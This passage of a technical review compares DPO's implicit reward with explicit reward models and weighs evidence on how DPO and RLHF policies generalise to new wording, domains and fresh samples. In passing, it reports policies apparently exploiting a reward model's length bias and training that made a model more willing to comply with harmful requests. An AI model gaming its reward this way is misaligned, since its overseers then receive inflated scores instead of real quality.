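Here η is the learning rate and g is the weight on the pair. The tokens of ȳ affect the result only through its embedding. The reward rises if that embedding has a larger inner product with the chosen response's embedding than with the rejected one's. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so a response's reward can rise even if it shares no words with the chosen response.

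For the implicit reward the change is approximately

η g β² · [ Σ ρ(ȳₖ, y⁺ₗ) (hₖ · hₗ⁺) − Σ ρ(ȳₖ, y⁻ₗ) (hₖ · hₗ⁻) ]

Each sum runs over every position k in the new response and every position l in the training response. The vectors hₖ, hₗ⁺ and hₗ⁻ are the embeddings just before those positions. Similar embeddings still matter, but now a coefficient ρ multiplies each inner product, and ρ depends on the tokens themselves. For tokens a and b it is

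ρ(a, b) = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

The two probabilities are the policy's own. The overlap measures how similar the policy's predictions are at the two positions, and is found by multiplying each token's probabilities at those positions and summing over the whole vocabulary. If the two tokens are the same, ρ is positive, but if they differ, it can be negative. This is most likely when each token would have fitted well in the other's place, as synonyms would. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from the words that could have replaced it.

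A made-up example shows the effect. A policy answers a question with a single token, which is "yes" with probability 0.4, "certainly" with 0.3, "no" with 0.2 or "nope" with 0.1. The complete responses are embedded as (1, 0.2) for "yes", (0.9, 0.4) for "certainly", (−1, 0.2) for "no" and (−0.8, 0.5) for "nope". Training takes one step on a pair in which "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected. The table gives the changes when β, ηg and the length of the prompt's embedding are all 1.

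| Response | Role in training | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | Chosen | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| "no" | Rejected | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| "certainly" | None | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| "nope" | None | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The overlap here is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3. So ρ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4 for "certainly" and "yes", and 0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.2 for "certainly" and "no". Subtracting the second from the first gives the −0.2 in the table. This step raises the explicit reward of "certainly" relative to "nope" by 3.4, but doesn't change the gap between their implicit rewards.

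### The unseen-token theorem

Razin and colleagues prove that in a simple setting the implicit reward never learns this, however long training lasts. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The hidden embeddings stay fixed during training.
- Every training response is one token long.
- Each kind of reward is able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the reference model is the starting model.

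The responses in the test pairs are also one token long, but those tokens never appear as responses in the training data. Both rewards eventually fit the training data perfectly. The implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50 per cent at every step.

This is because each token has its own vector in the last layer, and training changes this vector only if the token appears in a training response. Training therefore leaves the vectors of two unseen tokens unchanged. Their probabilities may still change, but by the same factor, so their implicit rewards remain tied, which counts as half a correct answer.

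Training the explicit reward model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between embeddings. The vector u gradually turns towards the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly, which could be all of them or very few. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the model's accuracy on test pairs unless the embeddings are already well organised.

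The theorem is best read as isolating one mechanism, not as a forecast of accuracy, because real responses run to hundreds of tokens, nearly all of which appear somewhere in the training data, and real training also changes the embeddings. The theorem also applies only to new responses. Im and Li, whom Razin and colleagues cite, proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

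### A test with paraphrases

Razin and colleagues tested whether the mechanism still holds when training updates the whole network. They trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen response was one of four fixed phrases expressing agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected response was one of four expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: no".

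Both rewards ranked these phrases perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. The researchers then replaced the phrases with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit reward models still scored 100 per cent. The implicit rewards scored about 2 per cent, and other learning rates and values of β made little difference.

A score of 2 per cent is much worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards almost always ranked the responses in the wrong order. The choice of phrases may be partly responsible. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training phrases but none of the chosen ones. Training may therefore have made "My" a less likely opening, which would lower the implicit reward of any response that starts that way. If so, the implicit rewards clearly depended on surface wording.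 But two paraphrases on each side are too few to show how often ordinary paraphrases would reverse a ranking.

### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues' larger experiment used ordinary preference data and six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. To create a wording shift, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the responses in UltraFeedback's test pairs. Of the 40 paraphrases they checked by hand, 39 kept the original meaning.

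The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 200 pairs of each kind.

| Test pairs | Chat training, explicit | Chat training, implicit | Maths training, explicit | Maths training, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
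| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat data, explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit rewards on all three reworded versions of that data. On mathematics and code, which were new domains for these models, the implicit rewards were more accurate on two tests and tied on the third. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to new wording but do as well or better in new domains.

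The chat results support the first half of this conclusion less firmly than they seem to. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward models' scores by 6.5 points and the implicit ones' by 6.7. With translation, the explicit models' scores fell by 9 to 11 points and the implicit ones' by only about 3. The implicit rewards scored lower on the reworded pairs mainly because they already scored lower on the original ones.

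Razin and colleagues reply, in effect, that ordinary test pairs also involve a shift in wording, because they express familiar kinds of content in words the model did not see in training. That may be right, but a shortage of training data could also explain much of the gap. Lin and colleagues trained on far more of UltraFeedback and found the explicit reward model ahead by less than 3 points on held-out pairs, rather than 10.6. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, the explicit reward model's advantage grew as the number of training pairs fell.

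The maths results are better evidence, because both rewards were equally accurate on held-out pairs from their own maths dataset. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the explicit reward models scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit ones 51.5 per cent. Even implicit rewards trained on chat scored 73.7 per cent on these pairs. Still, calling the change of dataset a wording shift is a judgement, since two maths datasets can differ in other ways. The explicit models' score is also suspiciously high, since it exceeds their score on their own dataset. This suggests that correct and incorrect solutions differ in some easily detected way, perhaps in style, in both datasets.

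The implicit rewards' success in new domains comes from only a few tests. After maths training, both kinds of reward scored below 50 per cent on every version of the chat data, so neither had learned anything useful about chat. The remaining wins for the implicit rewards were on code, after both kinds of training, and on RewardBench's maths pairs, after chat training. Razin and colleagues leave their cause to future work. Lin and colleagues' results also count against a general rule, because their implicit reward did worse when the domain changed from Reddit posts to news.

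Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters if the reward will be used to train a policy. After adjusting for scale, Razin and colleagues found larger score gaps between the two responses in a pair with explicit reward models than with implicit ones, for instance 1.01 against 0.81 on held-out chat pairs. Earlier work they cite proved that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when the reward gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores.

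### Other possible causes

Razin and colleagues tested two other explanations with Llama-3.1-8B. The first is that an explicit reward model uses only the embedding of the finished response, while the implicit reward also depends on embeddings of the unfinished response, which might be misleading. To test this, they trained an explicit reward model on the average of all these embeddings. To test whether the reference model was responsible, they trained an implicit reward without one. The pattern of wins and losses stayed the same in both cases. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that removing the reference model narrows the gap without closing it.

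A third kind of reward model gives more direct support to the explanation based on tokens. Its reward is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when given a prompt and a response and asked whether the response is correct. Like the implicit reward, it uses token probabilities, but not those of the response's own tokens. After chat training it scored 66.7 per cent on paraphrases, close to the ordinary explicit reward models. After maths training it scored 91.8 per cent on RewardBench's maths pairs, where the implicit rewards were near chance.

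Others argue that DPO's reward ranks responses poorly because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues dispute this explanation with a test on graph puzzles. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* defends it and adds two further causes: DPO's objective needs a larger model to fit it well, and learning is inefficient because the vocabulary is large and most of its tokens are rare. The paper proposes removing the log-softmax, which turns raw token scores into log-probabilities, and using the raw scores as the reward. The abstract reports that this improves the implicit reward.

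In the four-word example, removing the log-softmax would solve half of the problem. Tokens would no longer share a fixed total, so "certainly" would not lose 0.2 when training favours "yes". But it would not gain anything either, because its own vector would still not change. The new reward would also differ from the one in DPO's derivation, so the policy would no longer be guaranteed to be the best one for that reward.

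### Results from 2026

In newer comparisons, DPO's implicit reward also scores lower than explicit reward models, though the controls are weaker. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. It averaged 55.4 per cent over chat, writing, reasoning and safety, while four explicit reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 61.9, 64.7, 68.0 and 70.0. Two of the four share Tulu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, but even these (64.7 and 68.0) come from a different project with its own training data, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of the type of reward.

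The implicit reward is still attractive for judging unfinished answers. Because it is a sum over tokens, it scores every part of a response, even if the training labels concern only complete ones. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers use these partial scores as feedback on separate steps of a solution during reinforcement learning. They need to know only whether the final answer was correct, which is much cheaper than paying people to label every step.

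## Do DPO-trained models do worse on new kinds of prompts?

The broadest comparison so far gives little reason to think that DPO-trained models do worse than RLHF-trained models on unfamiliar prompts. DPO's win rate sometimes drops further when the subject changes, but from a higher starting point. DPO's implicit reward has weaknesses as a judge, but a policy that ranks other models' answers poorly can still write good ones, so we can't infer from those weaknesses how well a DPO-trained model handles new prompts.

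### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human preferences from one domain, the source, and tested them on prompts from another, the target. For summarisation, the source was Reddit posts, with 92,000 preference pairs, and the target was news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For helpfulness, they trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a forum for cooks. For safety, the source was requests about cybercrime, and the target was requests about violence and physical harm.

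The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, followed by DPO, ORPO, KTO, PPO or GRPO. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. For PPO and GRPO, they trained an explicit reward model on the same source preferences that DPO used, so RLHF used no extra human labels.

An automated judge, GPT-5-nano, compared each model's output with a human-written one. The table gives win rates in per cent for the base models and for models trained only on source data. The gap, calculated before rounding, is the source win rate minus the target win rate, so a negative gap means the model did better on the new subject.

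| | Llama, source | Llama, target | Gap | OLMo, source | OLMo, target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | | | | | | |
| Base model | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 2.6 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 4.1 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | −1.0 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 6.5 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 8.3 |
| **Helpfulness** | | | | | | |
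| Base model | 54.6 | 61.4 | −6.8 | 60.7 | 57.3 | 3.3 |
| SFT | 60.7 | 60.1 | 0.7 | 61.3 | 64.4 | −3.1 |
| DPO | 60.7 | 61.5 | −0.7 | 60.3 | 57.5 | 2.7 |
| PPO | 55.1 | 58.1 | −3.0 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 2.8 |
| GRPO | 54.9 | 62.0 | −7.1 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 3.2 |

On summarisation with Llama, DPO's gap is more than eight times GRPO's, and PPO's gap is negative. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods which learn only from recorded preferences are "highly brittle under domain shift", though the rest of the table gives this little support. On helpfulness with Llama, DPO's gap is larger than RLHF's but still slightly negative. With OLMo, DPO's gap is smaller than RLHF's on both tasks.

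DPO, PPO and GRPO barely differ on the target prompts. With Llama, they all won between 58 and 60 per cent of comparisons on news articles. GRPO's win rate is higher than DPO's in all four cases, but never by more than 1.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points that the difference would have if each win rate came from 1,000 independent comparisons. PPO's win rate ranges from 1.6 points above DPO's to 3.4 points below it.

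### How to read a gap

DPO gained 30.3 points over the fine-tuned Llama model on Reddit posts and 22.0 on news, so its gap between Reddit and news grew by 8.3 points. GRPO gained 3.0 points over the same model on Reddit and 22.7 on news. Training on Reddit preferences therefore helped with news about equally under both methods, and DPO's gap is larger because it gained much more on Reddit.

PPO gained 23.6 points on news but lost 15.3 on Reddit, where it ended slightly below the untrained base model despite having a reward model for that task. This pattern looks more like the result of poor tuning than evidence of robustness.

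Most of DPO's gap also existed before any training, since the base Llama model had a gap of 29.0 points. Some of that may come from the human-written summaries that the models have to beat. Reddit users wrote these in one domain, and in the other they were highlights from professional news sites.

A model can have a small gap and still perform poorly. With OLMo, DPO's gap of −1.0 is the closest to zero of any method in the table's summarisation half, but the model won only about 41 per cent of comparisons in each domain, much as it did before training. When Karouzos and colleagues added news articles to the fine-tuning data and kept the same Reddit preferences, DPO's gap grew to 20.9 points, but its win rate on news rose from 41.7 to 66.9 per cent.

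That change also raised DPO's win rate on Reddit posts from 40.7 to 87.8 per cent, although the new fine-tuned model was no better on Reddit than the old one. Knowledge of news articles can't easily explain a jump of 47 points. The source-only DPO run with OLMo probably failed to train properly. If so, its tiny gap isn't evidence either way about how well DPO generalises.

The other DPO-style methods don't follow a consistent pattern either. Among the source-only models, ORPO did worst on news with Llama, at 35.3 per cent, and best with OLMo, at 54.0 per cent. If lacking a reward model made policies brittle, ORPO should have done badly with both.

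Karouzos and colleagues list one set of training settings for each method and evaluate only the final checkpoint. Their β for DPO, 0.1, is well above the best values that Liu and colleagues found for models of similar size. PPO's loss on Reddit suggests that its settings were poor too. Tuning each method separately could easily move these results by several points, and we can't predict the direction from the table.

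### From cybercrime to violence

The safety score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool does not flag as unsafe. When OLMo was trained only on source data, the gap in this score between cybercrime and violence was 11.6 points for DPO, −0.3 for GRPO and −12.3 for PPO. On these figures, PPO generalises best.

But the untrained OLMo model had about the same gap between categories as PPO. It scored 35.9 per cent on cybercrime and 48.2 per cent on violence, and PPO's gap stayed within a percentage point of that difference whatever data the researchers used. After fine-tuning on both categories, for example, PPO scored 36.6 and 49.5 per cent. The PPO model had apparently learned almost nothing about safety, so it had no safety gains to lose when the category changed.

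GRPO did only a little better with OLMo. It raised the cybercrime score by about 10 points, to 46.3 per cent, but the violence score fell slightly from the base model's, to 46.6 per cent. With Llama, GRPO raised both scores, from 38.4 to 43.9 per cent on cybercrime and from 32.9 to 39.5 per cent on violence.

KTO has no explicit reward model, yet with OLMo it scored 65.7 per cent on cybercrime and 61.6 per cent on violence, well above GRPO on both. With Llama it scored only 35.5 per cent on violence, below GRPO. The best method again depends on the base model. The score doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request could reach 100 per cent.

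### Adaptation data often matters more than the method

Developers rarely have preference labels for every subject, but they often have prompts and ordinary responses. Karouzos and colleagues tried three ways of using such material from the target domain:

- Mixed: fine-tune on responses from both domains, then train on source preferences.
- Target: fine-tune on target responses only, then train on source preferences.
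- Synthetic: have a larger model write responses to target prompts, and use these in both stages.

In the synthetic setting, Llama-3.3-70B wrote three responses to each prompt. The researchers marked each one as chosen and the original human response as rejected. The table gives win rates on news articles, with the source-only results for comparison.

| | SFT only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
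| Llama, source only | 36.1 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| Llama, mixed | 57.3 | 68.5 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama, target | 54.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 63.1 |
| Llama, synthetic | 83.4 | 78.5 | 61.4 | 80.2 |
| OLMo, source only | 39.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| OLMo, mixed | 40.4 | 66.9 | 42.9 | 55.9 |
| OLMo, target | 38.2 | 60.4 | 43.0 | 52.1 |
| OLMo, synthetic | 70.5 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 68.9 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the training objective. For Llama, replacing source data with synthetic target data raised the scores of both DPO and GRPO by more than 20 points, while the two differed by less than 1 point when trained only on source data. This pattern does not always hold, since DPO beat PPO by 24 points with OLMo in the mixed setting. DPO did best in that setting with both models. On this evidence, a developer with some news summaries but no preference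 data about news would have done better with DPO than with either form of RLHF.

An extra round of fine-tuning before DPO also made a difference. When Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on news and then ran DPO on Reddit preferences, the model won 56.8 per cent of comparisons on news. Fine-tuning it on Reddit between those two steps raised this to 65.6 per cent, and raised the win rate on Reddit from 67.8 to 91.9 per cent. They suggest that the extra step brings the model's responses closer to those in the preference pairs. This hypothesis fits the earlier evidence that DPO does worse when the reference model's responses differ greatly from those in the data.

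Cutting the synthetic set to a tenth of its size changed the news win rate by less than 1.5 points for SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO, so a small set was enough. In the safety tests with OLMo, synthetic data raised the scores of KTO, ORPO and GRPO to above 99 per cent on cybercrime and above 95 per cent on violence, far higher than any change of method did.

However, the high win rates on news are partly circular. In a check of 200 synthetic news pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's summary to the human one 96.5 per cent of the time. The same judge then measured how often the trained models beat human summaries. A small model could therefore score well by copying the larger model's style, whether or not news readers would like the result. Plain fine-tuning on the synthetic responses gave Llama its best result, which suggests that the model gained more from imitation than from learning preferences.

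### The cost in variety

To measure that imitation, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles. They defined semantic diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, so a score near 0 means a model keeps writing the same thing.

| Llama, news summaries | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
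| Mixed | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Synthetic data nearly eliminated variety in the summaries from SFT and the DPO-style methods, while those from PPO and GRPO stayed more varied. Without synthetic data, PPO and GRPO did not consistently produce more varied summaries than the other methods. PPO's were the least varied of all, and GRPO's were less varied than KTO's.

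The loss of variety is visible in the summaries. After synthetic training, the DPO model used the same template to summarise articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football. The template begins "The article discusses" and continues with what "the author" argues or describes. About 10 per cent of the model's summaries followed it, close to the larger model's rate, compared with 0.2 per cent of the human summaries. Low variety may not matter in a news summary, where the facts should stay the same from one sample to the next, but it would matter more in fiction or brainstorming.

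The judge's preferences may also explain why helpfulness hardly changed between engineering and cooking. One cook asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The DPO model trained on engineers' answers explained that the vegetables keep fat from running onto the oven floor, where it would smoke or catch fire. Karouzos and colleagues found that the judge, GPT-5-nano, tended to rate such answers as helpful even when they sounded out of place on a cooking forum.

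Volunteers also judged 60 pairs of answers from each forum. The judge agreed with individual volunteers between 62 and 80 per cent of the time, while volunteers agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on engineering and 77 per cent on cooking. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one more volunteer, which is good enough to detect the 20-point effects of adaptation data but not to rank methods that differ by one or two points.

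### Earlier comparisons

The first test of DPO on a new domain used the same move from Reddit to news but had the opposite result. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies on Reddit preferences, then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' news summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons and PPO 26 per cent when both always chose the most likely next token, and DPO led by 8 points with slightly more random sampling. On Reddit posts, DPO had won about 61 per cent and PPO about 57 per cent, so DPO's win rate was about 25 points lower on news and PPO's about 31 points lower.

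PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO cannot use. That should have favoured PPO, so DPO's lead is more impressive. However, the result comes from a single pair of policies and depends on how well DPO's inventors tuned PPO.

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that earlier work had underrated PPO. When they tuned it carefully, it outperformed DPO in dialogue, safety and programming. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, DPO did far worse than PPO, which brought a 34-billion-parameter model to 22.4 per cent. AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, scored 16.4 per cent.

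In the programming experiments, the reward came from running each program on test cases, so the result does not show that learned reward models generalise well. The test cases could check every new program almost perfectly, which is impossible for most questions about style or helpfulness. On safety, DPO improved a great deal when Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on responses from the safety dataset. Extra fine-tuning also helped in the later news experiments. Most of Xu and colleagues' test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so their experiments mainly test unseen prompts within a familiar domain.

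*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) tested models on a wide range of benchmarks and found a smaller advantage for PPO, up to 2.5 points in mathematics and up to 1.2 points in general domains. Better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Larger reward models raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points but helped little elsewhere. When RLHF uses a reward model that is larger than the policy or has seen more data, any lead over DPO may come from those extra resources rather than from reinforcement learning.

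Another often-cited study, first released by Kirk and colleagues in 2023, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, not with DPO. It found that RLHF generalised better to new inputs, especially when these differed greatly from the training data, but made outputs less diverse. In the Llama summaries, PPO likewise did much better on news than fine-tuning alone, but DPO improved on fine-tuning almost as much. The benefit that Kirk and colleagues found may therefore come from training on preferences, with or without an explicit reward model.

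### Instructions, languages and reasoning

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended that work to DPO, KTO and ORPO. They started from one fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model and used the same mixture of general instructions and safety data for every method and for PPO's reward model. They tested the policies on instructions from the training distribution and on three other datasets: a second collection of general instructions, multi-step instructions, and Reddit posts to summarise. They used two further datasets to test safety on unfamiliar requests.

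The best method depended on the quality measured. All the methods gave similarly factual answers to familiar instructions, but DPO and KTO were more factual than the others on unfamiliar ones. PPO and DPO were the safest and the most robust to changes in the safety prompts, while ORPO's safety fell sharply when the prompts changed. When refusing harmful requests, PPO best balanced conciseness with offering useful alternatives. These results don't fit the idea that DPO loses robustness in general.

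This safety measure is more informative than counting flagged responses, because it also penalises models for refusing harmless requests. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with human annotators on 98.4 per cent of safety decisions. It also drafted the reference answers for the unfamiliar safety prompts, which people then reviewed and corrected, so it may have been biased towards those answers, but that would lower every method's scores. A more serious limitation is that LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023, and its fine-tuned versions left far more room for improvement than recent models do.

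The effects of DPO can also carry over to new languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* reports results for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training it with DPO on English data alone cut its probability of producing toxic text from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent across 17 languages. The study did not include an RLHF run for comparison, so an explicit reward model might have done as well or better. Still, DPO could hardly have had this effect in other languages if it had taught the model only the surface wording of the English training pairs.

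Comparisons on reasoning give more evidence about how well models learn a task than about how well that learning transfers to new ones. *MetaGDPO* (2025) compares GRPO with a DPO variant trained on groups of responses that stronger models wrote in advance. It argues that these high-quality responses speed up early learning, whereas GRPO is better suited to tasks that require exploration, and it suggests using the DPO variant as a warm-up. This does not show which method would do better on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

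Benchmarks for new domains also cover only the changes that researchers think to look for. Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes an analysis of how preference training had changed one of its models. The training had made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, which safety tests can catch. It had also made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change that researchers would be unlikely to test for.

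## Is the cause the missing reward model or the missing fresh samples?

Unlike ordinary DPO, RLHF uses an explicit reward model and trains on fresh samples, which are responses generated by the policy being trained. Most comparisons change both at once, so they cannot show which one matters. The few experiments that change one at a time suggest that both do. Policies trained on fresh samples usually end up much better than policies trained on old ones when the same judge is used for both. An explicit reward model is also a better judge than DPO's implicit reward when the samples are equally fresh.

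Many of these experiments use online DPO, in which a judge, often an explicit reward model, labels the policy's own new responses.

### The same loss on different data

Swamy and colleagues compared offline (standard) DPO with online DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Offline DPO trained directly on human comparisons. For online DPO, they trained an explicit reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new preference pair. Both methods used the same loss, learning rate, β and number of updates.

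The table gives the percentage of comparisons with human-written summaries that each policy won, averaged over three training runs. GPT-4o was the judge.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
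| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

From the same starting point, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes. With 600 test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its size. Extra training doesn't explain the gap, because a second pass of offline DPO added only 2.5 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also evaluated the policies without GPT-4o, by measuring how well they fitted the preference data, with a penalty for KL divergence. Online DPO still did better. They had spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO, which scored well above previously published results.

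The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of fresh samples. When online DPO started from the DPO model, that model also became the new reference, which by itself lets the policy move further from the original reference. The fairest comparison is therefore between 56.1 and 49.7. In the online runs, the researchers also multiplied the model's token scores by 10 when computing probabilities, to match the low temperature used for sampling, and this changes how quickly the DPO loss levels off.

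A larger problem for the present question is that online DPO changed both who wrote the responses and who labelled them. One of the follow-up experiments helps here. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human data with pairs that the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model had written and GPT-4o had labelled. Offline DPO on these pairs won 56.8 per cent of comparisons, about as many as online DPO had won with a reward model. Sampling from the same fine-tuned model again and letting a reward model choose the pairs gave 58.8 per cent, a difference within the noise. So when the recorded pairs already came from the starting policy, the reward model added little in the first round. (GPT-4o was also the final judge, which probably raised all these scores.)

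The reward model was more useful in the next round. When it labelled new samples from the DPO policy, further training raised the win rate from 56.8 to 65.2 per cent. Offline DPO could not train on those samples because GPT-4o had not labelled them.

An implicit reward could also have labelled the fresh samples, but probably not as well, since Lin and colleagues' online DPO runs improved much less when the implicit reward was the judge.

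### The same judge on older samples

The opposite test keeps the judge the same and varies how fresh the samples are. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran it with IPO, the relative of DPO that has a finite target, on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and a set of chatbot comparisons. In place of people, a preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies. The policies and the smaller preference model that guided online training each had 770 million parameters.

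Online training generally gave better policies than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. If anything, the experimental setup favoured offline training, because Tang and colleagues tried several settings for it and only one for online training.

They then saved every pair from an online run, along with the small preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the tasks, though it came close to the online result on the chatbot comparisons. Shuffling kept the same responses and labels but removed the match between the responses and the policy learning from them, so neither a missing preference model nor a lack of variety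 can explain the drop in performance. A little shuffling did no harm, so the match need not be exact.

Training offline on better responses did not make up for the lack of fresh samples. When Tang and colleagues built a dataset from the responses of the final, highly successful online policies, offline training on it produced a policy only slightly better than the fine-tuned model. Generating the pairs with a model close to the starting policy did help, which agrees with the GPT-4o experiment above.

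Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh samples have any value of their own, since a reward model's labels on them add no human judgements. They also note that, given the reward model and unlimited computation, one could compute the best policy without sampling. Both points are correct, but they concern what is possible in principle. Actual training takes a few thousand small steps, and the shuffling test suggests that these steps work best on responses the policy is currently likely to produce.

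### How fresh do the samples have to be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they synchronised the model generating the responses with the model being trained. In the offline runs they never synchronised the two, so all the responses came from the starting model. In the semi-online runs, which fall between offline and fully online training, they did so every few updates.

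The same two scorers were used throughout. An existing reward model with 8 billion parameters scored responses to general instructions, and a program scored mathematics by checking the final answer. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 set of mathematics problems and scores on two instruction benchmarks with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
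|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement in mathematics and less than a quarter of its improvement on AlpacaEval. Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO, except on Arena-Hard with updates every 10 steps. In mathematics, even a delay of 100 steps between updates did not reduce performance. On general instructions, the same delay made training unstable, but there a full pass over the 1,000 training prompts took only 32 steps. A delay also lets many machines generate responses in parallel while training continues.

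GRPO uses a quite different loss from online DPO but did about as well, performing worse on two of these tests and better on the third. With the same scorer and equally fresh samples, the choice between DPO's loss and reinforcement learning made less difference than the choice between old and new samples.

The mathematics results are more convincing. On general instructions, online policies wrote longer and longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the policies were exploiting the reward model's bias towards length, and chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this. The answer checker used for mathematics has no such bias. It is also not a learned reward model, so fresh samples can help even when the scoring is nearly perfect.

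Online DPO also outperformed offline DPO in work on proteins and images. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to protein structure prediction and measured success by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. On the one protein in this comparison, offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 whether the labelling budget was 100, 500 or 1,000, while online DPO improved steadily to 0.71. For an image generator, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found online DPO ahead of offline DPO on all five metrics, by 3 to 19 points. However, the offline image pairs came from an existing dataset, so the source of the images changed as well as their freshness.

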